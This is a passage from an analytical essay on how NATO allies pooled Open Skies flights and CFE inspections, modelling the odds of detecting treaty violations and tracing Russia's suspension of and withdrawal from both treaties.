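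NATO could have managed its flights more as it managed CFE inspections, because the treaty allows two or more states to form a group and redistribute their flights among themselves. Russia and Belarus formed a group, and so did Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (the Benelux countries), but NATO as a whole did not. One drawback may have been that outside states can fly over one member of a group up to 50 percent more often than their quota for it, if they fly less over the others. If NATO had formed a group, Russia could have moved flights from small allies to Germany or the United States.

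### Who flew over Russia and Belarus in 2008

Almost every ally that carried out flights wanted to fly some of them over Russia and Belarus. The table counts each state's places on the 42 flights that Spitzer lists for 2008. A flight shared by two states counts as two places.

| Member | Places on flights over Russia and Belarus | Of these, on shared flights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 5 |
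| Germany | 6 | 5 |
| France | 4 | 2 |
| Turkey | 4 | 0 |
| Canada | 3 | 1 |
| Italy | 3 | 2 |
| Norway | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 1 |
| Finland | 2 | 2 |
| Poland | 2 | 0 |
| Benelux, Georgia, Lithuania, Romania, Spain, Sweden | 1 each | 0 |
| Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Greece, Latvia, Slovenia | 1 each | 1 each |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

The 21 members in the table had 55 places on 42 flights. Without sharing, they would have had to give up 13 of those places. Germany had reached its limit of six with only one flight of its own.

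The allies competed for these flights mostly with one another, since only two of the 42, one Georgian and one Swedish, had no ally taking part. But Georgia, Sweden and Finland had the same rights under the treaty as any ally, so NATO could not have divided the flights without them.

Russia and Belarus also used all 42 of their own flights, but spread them over 27 hosts, counting the Benelux countries as one, with no more than four flights over any host. The Russian Foreign Ministry has argued that the treaty did not favour Russia, because Russia had to receive far more flights than other members.

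### Shared flights

States shared flights from the outset. Negotiators wrote the first distribution into the treaty in 1992, and it gave ten states 11 places on nine flights over Ukraine. The United States shared one flight with Canada, and Italy shared another with Turkey. Nine flights was the limit for Ukraine, because hosts had to accept only 75 percent of their quotas in the treaty's first years. The plan had 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, below the limit of 31.

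By 2005 there was no room left under the limit. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Distribution of active quotas for observation flights in the year 2005* gives 21 members 40 places on exactly 31 flights over Russia and Belarus. The total stays within the limit only if a shared flight counts once against the host's quota, however many states take part.

However, the treaty has no general rule for sharing. The Russian Federation's *Distribution and accounting procedures for active quotas* (2010) explains that the practice arose when requests to fly over a country exceeded its quota, and asks the commission for a detailed rule on how to count shared flights. Germany was content with the practice and told the same 2010 conference that sharing had so far let every state receive the flights it requested.

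Sharing also saved money, and states could arrange it after the yearly decision. Between January and July 2008, the commission revised its plan three times to add flights that the United States would share with Poland, Georgia and Turkey. The joint American and Georgian flight over Russia took place from 28 to 31 July, shortly before Russia and Georgia went to war.

Allies also shared flights with Russia over countries outside NATO. Under the 2008 plan, Russia shared a flight over Georgia with the United Kingdom, one over Croatia with Italy and one over Finland with France. Sweden, which was not then an ally, joined Russia for a flight over the United States.

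Allies reserved their Open Skies flights in advance, so a state could wait until summer to use its flights without losing them to another state that acted sooner. This helped in 2014, when the Vienna Document inspections in Russia ran out in March. Western states still carried out about twenty Open Skies flights over the Russian side of the Ukrainian border between April and July (Spitzer 2018, *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*).

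### One sensor pod for ten states

A CFE inspection team could travel on any suitable transport aircraft, but an Open Skies team needed one with approved cameras and room for about 20 people. All treaty members had the right to help check each type of aircraft and its sensors before anyone could use them. The check ensured, for example, that the cameras could not show details smaller than 30 centimetres, a resolution that is enough to identify a tank but not to study its equipment closely.

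Few states wanted to pay for this alone. Spitzer counted eight that operated Open Skies aircraft in early 2009: Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Russia, Sweden, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. Another ten (nine by 2011), known as the Pod Group, shared a single pod of cameras that attached under the wing of a C-130 Hercules, a military transport aircraft. The pod held a video camera, a panoramic camera and three other cameras, one pointing straight down and one to each side. The members used transport aircraft from their own air forces, so the pod was the only special equipment they had to buy. Because they shared one pod, only one member could fly a mission at a time.

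Most of the others rented an aircraft from a state that operated one. The treaty expressly allows this and lets the renting state put its own people on board to direct the mission. A host can also insist that the visitors use one of its own aircraft.

Some large allies stayed in the programme by renting aircraft. Germany lost its only Open Skies aircraft in a mid-air collision in 1997, and its parliament did not approve money for a replacement until 2015. Germany still took part in ten flights in the 2008 plan, as many as France and more than any other ally except the United States.

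The United Kingdom retired its ageing aircraft in April 2008 and told other members that it would only receive flights from then on. The United States protested and offered the British a place on a flight with an American aircraft. The British government then agreed to continue flying in 2009 with partners or leased aircraft. The United States also used other countries' aircraft and looked for partners that could supply them for some of its own flights.

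### Who could see the images

The observing state and the host each receive a set of the images. Any other member can ask the observing state for copies at a nominal price but must tell the host, and all members learn who has bought what. The observing state must also send every member a report within seven days of leaving, with the route, the weather and the times when each sensor was on.

The allies chose to share their CFE inspection reports through the VERITY database, but an Open Skies state must let any other member buy the images from its flights. If Norway flies over Russia, for example, Belarus can buy the pictures as easily as Germany can. CFE reports also contain what inspectors counted and concluded, while Open Skies members exchange images, and each government can keep its own analysis of them private.

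The images are also harder to dispute than an inspector's notes, because both sides have people on the aircraft and can monitor the processing of the film. A single flight in fair weather can cover 30 to 50 military sites. That is comparable to the number of CFE inspections Russia had to accept in a year, although aerial images can't show how many tanks are inside a shed.

Few members used their right to copies. In 2004 only Finland, Germany, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States bought any. By early 2009 Russia had bought copies once, after Canada, France and Italy flew over Georgia in April 2008. The United States bought images from other states' flights over Russia and Belarus, although it had the largest share of flights over those countries and had its own satellites. The copies were probably more valuable to states without satellites, such as Finland. Some smaller countries reportedly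 did not even analyse the images from their own flights and valued the missions mainly for contact with other militaries.

Images were cheap to buy, so a state must have had other reasons to join a shared flight, probably including a say in the route. A Baltic state could buy pictures of whichever Russian bases the Americans had chosen, but it had to take part in the planning to have a particular garrison photographed.

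### The year without flights

The distribution required consensus, so any member could block all of it. Turkey and Greece had already shown this danger in 2011, when they disagreed over whether Cyprus's application to join should appear on the commission's agenda. Their dispute blocked almost all decisions until July 2012, although the members still agreed on the flights for 2012.

A dispute between Georgia and Russia stopped the flights in 2018. From 2004 to 2011, Russia flew over Georgia once a year, together with the United Kingdom. After the 2008 war, Russia recognised two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of a non-member country. In May 2010, Russia used this rule to reject an American and Romanian flight plan near Abkhazia, which the other members regarded as part of Georgia. Georgia responded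 in April 2012 by refusing all flights with Russian participation over its territory.

In October 2017 Russia asked for a flight over Georgia in 2018. Georgia refused to approve any distribution that included one, Russia did not withdraw its request, and no quota flights took place from 1 January 2018. Crews kept in practice with training flights. The members reached agreement again on 22 October 2018, after Russia left Georgia out of its requests for 2019. The Russian Foreign Ministry still blamed the year without quota flights on Georgia's "gross, totally unjustifiable breach of its obligations", as quoted in Interfax's *Distribution of quotas for 2019 observation flights does not remove problem* (2018).

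The treaty has a fallback that seems like it should have prevented this. If members can't agree within three weeks on the flights for a particular state, the previous year's distribution for that state remains in force. Spitzer's account doesn't explain why members didn't use this rule. They may have insisted on agreeing to all the year's flights together, so a dispute over one flight held up the rest.

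### Two withdrawals and a dispute over data

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and it left on 22 November. The US government cited Russian violations, including a 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad. The other allies shared the complaint, and NATO said that Russia had restricted flights for many years, but many allies regretted the American decision. In October 2020 Germany moderated the talks on flights for 2021. According to the Arms Control Association, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, described the distribution of flights as successful.

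Russia was more concerned about the images. The United States could no longer buy copies, but most of the remaining members were its allies and might pass theirs on. Under the treaty, members may use the data only for the treaty's purposes, but they are not expressly forbidden to give copies to a non-member. Russia would have had no way to check whether they did. It therefore demanded written guarantees that the remaining members would not pass data to Washington. It also wanted assurances that it could keep flying over American bases in Europe.

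Russia did not get the guarantees it wanted, and in January 2021 it announced that it was preparing to leave. It also said it would not accept special procedures to make an American return easier, according to SIPRI. The new American administration decided in May not to rejoin, and Russia's withdrawal took effect that December. The right to buy images had worked while the United States and Russia were both members, but after the United States left, it led Russia to suspect that the Americans were still getting the images.

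The treaty remains in force for 32 states, and their representatives still meet in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Belarus stayed in after Russia left and attends the meetings, according to its government's website, Belarus.by. The Bundeswehr Verification Center has scheduled an international Open Skies course for 13 to 24 April 2026. But 28 of the 32 members are now NATO allies. If the allies still refrain from flying over one another, they can make observation flights only over Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, and unarmed aircraft can't safely fly over the war in Ukraine.

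## How much did pooling improve the chance of finding a violation?

An ally that led only a few inspections a year was unlikely to find a violation on its own. Pooling could improve its chances in three ways. The allies could share reports, so each government learned what every team had seen. They could avoid sending two teams to the same site. They could also carry out more inspections by using the whole quota.

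### Ten allies and a hundred sites

Suppose a country has N sites, and v of them hold more weapons than it declared. If inspectors visit n different sites at random, their chance of visiting at least one of the v is

1 − C(N − v, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N, and C(N − v, n) is the number of those choices that miss every violating site. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing them all.

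The table applies the formula to a country with 100 sites, five of them in violation, and ten allies with two inspections each.

| What a government knows | Different sites visited | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own two reports | 2 | 10% |
| All twenty reports, with the allies crowding onto twelve sites | 12 | 48% |
| All twenty reports, with each ally choosing at random | about 18 on average | 64% |
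| All twenty reports, with no repeats | 20 | 68% |

Most of the improvement comes from sharing reports. Ten allies choosing at random from 100 sites seldom pick the same one, so agreeing on targets adds only four percentage points. It adds 20 points if the allies would otherwise concentrate on the same twelve sites. NATO members did favour some targets, especially Russia, so their gain from avoiding repeats was probably between those two figures. The chance of finding a violation also depends on the total number of inspections, and would fall to 42 percent if the ten allies used only half of theirs, on ten different sites.

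Without sharing, there is still a 64 percent chance that some ally finds a violation. That ally would probably tell the others, because it would want their support in the Joint Consultative Group. Allies are least likely to share clean reports, but those are useful too. If 13 or more of the 100 sites were in violation, twenty inspections at different sites would all come up clean less than 5 percent of the time, so twenty clean reports are good evidence that fewer than 13 sites are in violation. By the same standard, two clean reports show only that fewer than 78 are.

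The example assumes that inspectors can reach every site, that the host can't predict their choice or move weapons to avoid them, and that governments believe one another's reports. Most importantly, it assumes that a team at a violating site notices the violation. If teams notice only half the time, the 68 percent chance falls to 41 percent, and the lone ally's 10 percent falls to 5 percent. A repeat visit can then help because the second team may notice what the first one missed. New sites are still the better choice, since visiting ten sites twice gives only a 33 percent chance.

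### The allies' own numbers

Before the treaty was signed, the American analysts Strait and Sicherman (1990) used decision analysis to study how many inspections each country should have, in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*. They treat the "degree of coordination with and reliance on inspections by NATO allies" as a policy decision. Governments would also have to decide how large a violation had to be to matter militarily, what risks of missing one or making a false accusation they could accept, and how much extra intrusion better verification was worth.

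The quota a government needs depends on whose inspections it will count. In the example, an ally that wants a 68 percent chance of finding a violation needs two inspections of its own if it accepts the other nine allies' reports, and 20 if it accepts none. Ten allies that all refused to rely on one another would need a total of 200 inspections in a country with 100 sites.

More inspections also bring more false alarms. If teams wrongly report a violation at one compliant site in a hundred, twenty inspections of a fully compliant country will produce at least one false report 18 percent of the time. Some disputes will be about definitions. In September 1992 a Russian team in Germany recorded that American ambulances built on the M-113 troop carrier should count as armoured personnel carriers, which the Americans denied. According to Harahan and Kuhn, the same team leader found another 30 of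 these ambulances at a depot two days later and repeated the complaint.

Koulik and Kokoski estimated the chances for the CFE Treaty itself. They used a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^X, where p is the share of objects of verification in violation and X is the number of inspections. The formula assumes inspectors can pick the same object twice, which makes little difference with numbers like these. They concluded that if a tenth of the Eastern group's objects held too many weapons, coordinated inspections in the baseline period were virtually certain to find at least one violation.

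The next table uses the exact formula and the 1,507 objects the Eastern states declared in February 1991. Belgium's share under the VCC's formula was seven inspections, the committee gave the United States 45, and the allies had 251 in total.

| Inspections | Chance if 1% of objects are in violation | Chance if 10% are in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 52% |
| 45 | 37% | 99% |
| 126 (half the allied total) | 73% | over 99% |
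| 251 | 94% | over 99% |

If one object in ten had been in violation, the United States would hardly have needed its allies' reports, while Belgium alone would have had only about an even chance of finding a violation. If one in a hundred had been, no ally could have been confident of finding one alone. Koulik and Kokoski doubted that a large violation could be so concentrated. To hide a 10 percent excess at 1 percent of its objects, a country would have to keep about ten times the permitted number of weapons at each, which other surveillance would surely detect. Pooling therefore helped small allies most, and it was most useful for finding modest violations at a few sites.

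### Deterrence

Inspections can also discourage a country from cheating in the first place. Lowenthal (1992), in *The CFE Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress, expected this to be their main purpose. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, compare what a host can expect from cheating and from complying. Let x be the chance that the inspecting side responds if the host cheats, and y the chance that it leaves the host alone if the host complies. The host values undetected cheating at 1 and a false accusation at 0. In between are V3, its value for compliance that the other side accepts, and V2, its value for being caught cheating. The host does better by complying if

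x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1

If V3 is 0.8, V2 is 0.2 and the inspectors never make a false accusation, x must be more than 25 percent. If the allies respond to every violation they find, the lone ally's 10 percent chance of finding one would not deter this host, but even the 48 percent chance from crowded inspections would. The values are invented, and a host that expected more from cheating would be harder to deter.

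However, the host faces all twenty inspections whether or not the allies share their reports. Sharing reports deters the host mainly by making a joint response more likely. Avoiding repeat inspections and using the whole quota deter it more directly, because they raise the chance that a team will arrive while a violation is under way.

### What inspectors could see

The assumption that inspectors would notice a violation was often reasonable, since they were counting large vehicles. Escorts could keep them out of any entrance less than two metres wide, but no equipment covered by the treaty could fit through one. Sensitive areas were a greater problem. According to Harahan and Kuhn, escorts could refuse entry if they stated what equipment was inside and took steps to satisfy the team that there was nothing more. The inspectors' count there depended partly on what the host told them.

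Disputes over site boundaries weakened the assumption further. American teams formally recorded eight of them in the baseline period. At Novyy in Russia, on 4 September 1992, Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz showed his escorts a map, based on overhead photography, that put the outer boundary well beyond the one on the Russian diagram. The Russian officer in charge left to consult Moscow, then returned and refused to change his position. Harahan and Kuhn mention another diagram that split a dormitory between two declared sites.

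The detection formula would treat a unit as fully inspected even if the team had seen little of it. In May 1993, according to Harahan and Kuhn, Ukrainian escorts at Khmelnitskiy kept an American team out of three of the four battalions in the brigade it had come to inspect.

Adding inspections through pooling could not solve this problem, because the restrictions affected every ally's team. If a host can move tanks out of reach, sending ten teams is not much better than sending one. Shared reports helped show that the restrictions were a policy rather than one escort's mistake.

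They also gave the allies a reason for their repeated visits to Naro-Fominsk in October 1992. Russia had promised in Vienna to change its diagrams, and the visits showed that its officers had not yet done so. The Americans already knew what to look for, so they learned more by returning than they would have by inspecting a random site, even though, by the formula, clustering inspections at one installation is a poor use of a quota.

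### What the inspections found

The total number of inspections grew quickly at first. GAO (1993), the audit office of the US Congress, counted 595 by NATO states and about 310 by Eastern states in the treaty's first year. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, gives a total of 2,351 by November 1995. NATO counted over 3,500 by May 2003, and its latest figure for the whole life of the treaty is almost 6,000. Czempiel's count of about 5,700 by 1999 does not fit this sequence and may include inspections under other agreements.

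Even the lower figures overstate how many checks the formula applies to. Of NATO's 595 inspections in the first year, 264 were visits to watch weapons being destroyed, at places and times the host had announced. These visits tested whether the host was destroying weapons as it claimed, and some found problems. GAO described one case in which a country said it had destroyed 60 tanks but properly showed NATO inspectors the remains of only 39.

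Wallner writes that, apart from isolated cases, the 2,351 inspections produced no serious difficulties or signs of treaty violations. That record is fairly good evidence against widespread cheating at declared sites, because so many teams would probably have noticed it. It is weaker evidence against a few well-hidden weapons, and it is little help in judging the parts of the Caucasus where fighting kept inspectors out.

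The clearest case of inspectors checking undeclared weapons on the ground was at Urechye in Belarus. On 11 August 1992 Major Keith Oatman's American team landed in Minsk and, an hour later, asked to search what appeared to be a tank storage facility. The tanks there were missing from the data that governments exchanged in 1990. Belarus agreed to the search within two hours. The escorts let the team into the tank storage but kept them out of areas belonging to two declared units at the same installation, a tank regiment and a reconnaissance battalion.

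Pooling deserves little credit for finding the tanks at Urechye. Oatman's team was sent to inspect a large holding that the Americans already knew about. Their information probably came from satellites, which Lowenthal expected to be the source for challenge inspections in general. It is also unclear whether Belarus was hiding anything, because the original data were Soviet and Belarus included the tanks in its own declaration a few days later.

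Koulik and Kokoski had recommended combining such targeted inspections with random ones. Intelligence can direct a team to a suspicious place, but it can be wrong, and random inspections cover places that nobody suspects.

The largest compliance disputes did not begin with inspections either. Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union assigned about 3,500 weapons to naval infantry and coastal defence units and claimed these weapons were exempt. Western governments noticed because the Soviet figures were lower than their own intelligence estimates. Russia's excess of weapons on the treaty's flanks in 1995 was already known, because Moscow had been asking for months to have the limits changed.

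### How much was due to coordination?

No group of comparable states carried out CFE inspections without coordinating them, so the VCC's contribution cannot be measured directly. The Eastern group is the nearest comparison. Wallner argues that its record confirmed many people's fears that inspections by one country acting alone cost more, are harder to carry out and are less efficient. On average, the Eastern states received more than twice as many inspections as they carried out. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had carried out none by November 1995.

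The comparison is suggestive, but the Eastern states also had other difficulties. GAO found that they used only half of their baseline inspections, and that Russia carried out 105 of the 188 inspections. It also described high inflation and a shortage of arms control experts outside Russia, because many Soviet specialists had stayed in Russia. A shared schedule would not have solved these problems for a state like Moldova, which lacked an inspection service.

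If NATO had also used only half of its baseline inspections, its chance of finding a violation at 1 percent of objects would have been 73 percent instead of 94 percent. This 21-point difference is a generous estimate of how much coordination helped by getting the allies to use their whole quota, because they were richer than the Eastern states and would surely have used more than half of it without a committee.

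The gain from avoiding repeat inspections is harder to estimate because the timetable did not assign sites, and there seems to be no public count of how often two allies chose the same one. In the example, the largest gain came from sharing reports, which depended on the governments' willingness to share them. The VERITY database made sharing easier. Without it, the larger verification agencies could still have exchanged reports directly, but a small ally might have seen far fewer.

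### Did the allies trust one another's reports?

Sharing helps only if governments pass on what they find and believe what they receive. The allies were cautious from the start. In December 1989 US Secretary of State James Baker proposed a NATO verification staff to help members monitor compliance, but several allies rejected the idea, mainly because they feared that American views would dominate it. Koulik and Kokoski add that many allies later hesitated to give NATO detailed inspection plans, for security reasons.

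In September 1992, after inspections had begun, Lowenthal wrote that the allies had not decided how much of their findings to share. He expected trouble if the United States withheld its satellite data while asking others for their reports. An ally might then have to support an American accusation without seeing the evidence, or use one of its own inspections to check a place without fully knowing why.

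Allies could also doubt the quality of one another's work. Gregory Govan, a retired American brigadier general, writes in *Conventional Arms Control in Europe* that the thoroughness and usefulness of inspections "vary widely", and that some states greatly value having their own people on the ground. Govan favours a standing international inspectorate, partly because national teams have high staff turnover.

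American practice suggests that he is right about states wanting to see for themselves. In the first year, Americans saw 94 percent of the equipment that the Eastern states destroyed, because they joined many inspections led by other allies. GAO put the cost of joining them at over $2 million. American policy was to use every treaty right as fully as possible, so joining these inspections does not prove that the Americans distrusted Dutch or Italian reports. But if they had been content to rely on those reports, they could have saved much of the money.

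Guest inspectors also made reports easier to trust. By November 1995, guests had joined 1,247 of the 1,557 inspections that Western states led, according to Wallner. A government whose own officer had been on the team did not have to rely on another ally's account of what the team saw.

Pooling still helps a lot when a government only partly trusts its allies' reports. In the example with 100 sites, suppose a government fully trusts its own two reports but expects the other allies' teams to miss or withhold half of the violations at the sites they visit. Its chance of learning about at least one violation is then about 45 percent, which is well below the 68 percent it would have with full trust but more than four times its chance alone. This assumes that the violations left out are random. If every ally stayed silent about the same country for political reasons, their reports would add nothing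 about that country.

Allies that trusted a report could still disagree about whether it described a serious violation. Lowenthal pointed out that extra Soviet tanks were a much closer threat to the European allies than to the United States, so they might set different thresholds for a response. A single government could also take time to decide. In November 1993, US officials had still not decided whether to accept hundreds of destroyed weapons that Eastern states had reported or displayed incorrectly.

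## What happened to the shared quotas when Russia stopped accepting inspections?

On 12 December 2007, Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty. It no longer accepted inspections, carried out its own, or sent the other members the required data on its forces. A week later the VCC still divided inspections of Russia among the allies, but Russia never let another allied team in under the treaty.

### The suspension and the reasons for it

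Russia had given 150 days' notice in July. In its statement on the day the suspension took effect, published in the OSCE's *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2007), it argued that a Cold War treaty no longer suited European realities or Russian security. It said an updated version, the adapted treaty of 1999, had still not entered into force after eight years because NATO states tied their ratification to "far-fetched demands". Russia wanted compensation for the military potential NATO had gained by expanding, limits on stationing forces abroad, and an end to the flank limits on its own territory. It also wanted Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia to join the treaty, and the adapted version to enter into force quickly. It said it planned no massive build-up.

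The demands Russia objected to concerned its troops in Georgia and Moldova. At the Istanbul summit, where states signed the adapted treaty, Russia had promised to withdraw them, and the allies would not ratify until it did. Russia regarded the promise as political, with no legal link to the treaty. NATO responded to the suspension the same day, saying that the treaty did not provide for one and that the allies would keep meeting their own obligations for the time being.

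The Netherlands keeps the treaty's official record, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists objections to Russia's suspension from six allies, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and the United States. Russia replied in July 2008 that its right to withdraw from the treaty must include the lesser right to suspend it. This argument has some force, since Russia could have withdrawn at the same notice. But a state that withdraws also loses the treaty's benefits, while Russia stayed a member and went on receiving the allies' data.

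### A provisional share of Russia

Before the suspension began, the allies had agreed that they would at first go on exchanging data and accepting inspections while they saw what Russia did. *CFE* (2007), a leaked cable from the US Mission to NATO on a High-Level Task Force meeting of 15 November, calls this the "high road". Most allies thought they could keep this up only for a limited time. Canada had first wanted to withhold its data from Russia. France still hoped that President Putin would suspend the treaty on paper but keep applying it in practice.

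The VCC followed this policy on 19 December, after Germany dropped its suggestion to wait. The committee based the shares of inspections in Russia on the previous year's data and made them provisional, so it could divide the inspections again once it knew whether Russia would take part. According to the US Mission to NATO, the United States received two unrestricted quota inspections in Russia. Counting the supplementary inspections and the others open to it there, the United States could have led as many as ten, but it was not assured of leading any.

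Germany's doubts about access proved justified, but dividing the quotas was still useful. If several allies had sent uncoordinated requests for the same days, Russia could lawfully have postponed some under the limit on simultaneous inspections. By agreeing on a division, the allies could make sure that the suspension was Russia's only ground for refusing.

### Ninety refusals

The allies kept requesting inspections. In April 2008, officials from NATO governments told Boese (*Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension*) that some allies had "tested" the suspension this way and that Russia had refused every request. Germany later requested an inspection due to start on 8 July. *Ulyanov Says Russia Can Work From the Parallel Actions Package* (US Mission to the OSCE, 2008) counts Russia's refusal as the eleventh. Germany protested in the Joint Consultative Group, backed by France, Portugal,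 Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Russian delegate replied that a solution was a remote prospect and asked for regular talks in Vienna.

By 30 November 2010 Russia had rejected 90 inspection requests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011). In 2010 the United States sent 12 requests and the other allies sent 19. Russia answered each request with a formal notice "denying" the inspection because it had suspended the treaty. The allies' requests became more frequent, rising from fewer than two a month up to July 2008 to nearly three a month after that.

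Requesting an inspection took few resources, since the team presumably stayed home once Russia refused. Each refusal gave the allies another documented breach to raise in the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna. They could do no more than raise it, because the group works by consensus and Russia could block any decision.

The information for planning an inspection was also going out of date. Russia's last full annual data described its forces on 1 January 2007. It handed over a one-page summary for 2009, and the US Mission to the OSCE's *CFE/JCG* (2009) records a Russian delegate explaining why the total for the Leningrad military district left out a division at Pskov. The allies could use a page of totals to raise a question like that, but a team could hardly learn from it what to expect at a particular base. For information about Russian forces on the ground, the allies had to rely on Vienna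 Document visits, Open Skies flights until Russia left that treaty in 2021, and their own intelligence.

### Inspections in other countries

No other member followed Russia's example at first, so the allies could still use their quotas elsewhere. The table gives the U.S. State Department's figures for inspections of five countries' forces in 2010, up to 30 November.

| Forces inspected | Led by the United States | Led by other allies | Of the other allies' inspections, those with an American guest |
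|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| Belarus | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Armenia | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Azerbaijan | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Russia | 0 (12 refused) | 0 (19 refused) | 0 |
| Total carried out | 7 | 38 | 18 |

Eighteen of these 45 inspections went beyond what the hosts had to accept. Ukraine and Belarus allowed 13 extra visits that the inspecting states paid for, and Ukraine accepted another five under bilateral agreements. Even Belarus, a close Russian ally, accepted twice the required number of inspections from NATO teams, although it disputed how far a declared site extends.

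This work kept inspectors in practice, mixed teams in use, and some pressure on smaller states. Azerbaijan, for example, declared over 300 more weapons than its limits allowed, including more than 160 tanks. But that excess appeared in Azerbaijan's own data, and years of allied complaints had not removed it. The State Department judged that none of the compliance problems it described, in Russia or elsewhere, was militarily significant for NATO as a whole. It was much more worried about the damage the suspension was doing to the treaty. The VCC could send teams to every country that would admit them, but it could not make Russia admit them.

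### Why the allies waited four years

At a High-Level Task Force meeting in May 2008, the Netherlands presented four options, including starting to ratify the adapted treaty and opening separate talks on what might replace the old one. The US Mission to NATO (2008) reported that no other ally supported any of them. Some allies argued that if NATO also stopped applying the treaty, Russia would have an easy way out. A Norwegian official told the Americans privately that continuing to apply the treaty was not difficult and sent the right message.

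The war between Russia and Georgia that August strained this agreement. The US Mission to NATO's *September 11, 2008 HLTF* (2008) describes three camps. Germany, with some support from Belgium, Greece and Italy, wanted to keep the treaty separate from the war. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Romania and Bulgaria wanted a quicker response, and a larger group around France preferred to wait until mid-October. The British delegate said that Russia had driven a squad of tanks "right through the preamble of the CFE Treaty", but even the British thought it was too early to cut Russia off from data and inspections. All the allies put unity first, so in practice the most cautious governments determined how quickly the alliance responded.

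The change came after talks on a new framework stalled in 2011. Russia would not return to the existing treaty or accept the principle that foreign troops need the host country's consent, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*. On 22 November the United States announced that it would no longer send Russia its annual data or treaty notifications, or accept Russian inspections. Other allies made similar announcements that month. The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* describes these as national statements carrying out a collective NATO decision. Georgia and Moldova, which were not allies, did the same. All of these countries kept applying the treaty to its other members, and the allies said they would resume applying it to Russia if Russia resumed applying it too.

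Refusing Russian inspections changed little, because Russia had stopped carrying them out in 2007. Withholding data from Russia mattered more, because Russia had received the allies' figures in four December exchanges without sending its own full figures in return. The decision probably also ended the series of inspection requests that Russia refused, since a request to inspect is itself a notification under the treaty.

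### Two groups after NATO's enlargement

The treaty's two groups had stopped matching the two sides well before the suspension. By 2004, six of the Eastern group's 14 members (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia) had joined NATO. They formally stayed in the Eastern group, which was responsible for dividing its own inspections, but they now took their shares from the VCC. The number of allies with a claim on inspections had grown from 16 to 22, while the number of countries they wanted to inspect had fallen to eight.

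Russia, meanwhile, was inspecting some NATO members under the rules for countries in its own group. Poland and Russia were both still formally in the East, so Poland did not have to accept more than five Russian inspections a year. This cap would seldom have mattered in a smaller state such as Hungary, where the ordinary limit of half the host's quota was already below five.

Russia's recorded complaints were mostly about weapons. It argued that enlargement had taken NATO over the treaty's limits for a group of states. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) calls this false, because the limits applied to the treaty's Western group, which the newer allies never joined. This is legally sound, since Polish tanks still counted towards the Eastern total, but it doesn't answer the political complaint, because the treaty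 was meant to balance two alliances and now counted six NATO members on the Eastern side. The Baltic states and Slovenia were outside the treaty, with no limits or inspections, and the original treaty had no procedure for admitting them.

The adapted treaty would have replaced the group limits with a ceiling for each country's forces and another for all the forces on its territory, and it would have allowed new members to join. Without groups, the clause that let each group divide its own inspections would have lost its purpose, and the VCC would presumably have relied on an understanding among allies, as it did for the Vienna Document. To prepare for the change, Germany, Canada, France and the United Kingdom asked the Americans at the time of the December 2007 meeting about joint training for inspections under the adapted treaty.

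The adapted treaty never entered into force, because every member had to ratify it and only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia had fully done so by spring 2008. Wolfgang Zellner, a German specialist on European security, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Can This Treaty Be Saved?* that NATO bore part of the blame. He saw enlargement as one of the main causes of the crisis, and thought that tying ratification to the withdrawal of Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova brought it to a head. He quotes a 2002 German government report that warned against that link. NATO maintains that the allies agreed to the adapted treaty on the basis of Russia's promise to withdraw.

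Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, puts more weight on Russia's wish to dominate its neighbourhood, increasingly by using its armed forces there. If he is right, ratifying the adapted treaty might not have kept Russia in for long. Russia complained about outdated blocs, yet in November 2007 its negotiator asked for a collective ceiling on NATO's forces at the level of the old group limits, which would have brought back part of what the adapted treaty was supposed to abolish.

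### Withdrawal in 2023

Russia announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November. The first reason it gave in its notice was that NATO had taken in new members while the treaty's groups stayed the same. It also cited the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of conventional weapons by other members. It called Finland's entry into NATO that April, with Sweden expected to follow, "the last straw".

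Hours after Russia left, the allies that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it. NATO said it was "unsustainable" for them to comply while Russia did not, according to RFE/RL's *NATO Countries Suspend Participation In Cold War-Era Security Pact After Moscow's Withdrawal*. The American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also gave a military reason, saying that suspension would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises.

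The allies suspended the treaty even though they had told Russia in 2007 that it contained no right to suspend. Most of those that gave a legal basis cited a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground in international law outside the treaty. They pointed to the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's departure from the treaty, a far greater change than anything Russia had cited in 2007. Germany added that its remaining obligations had become largely one-sided and had lost their "most substantial reward".

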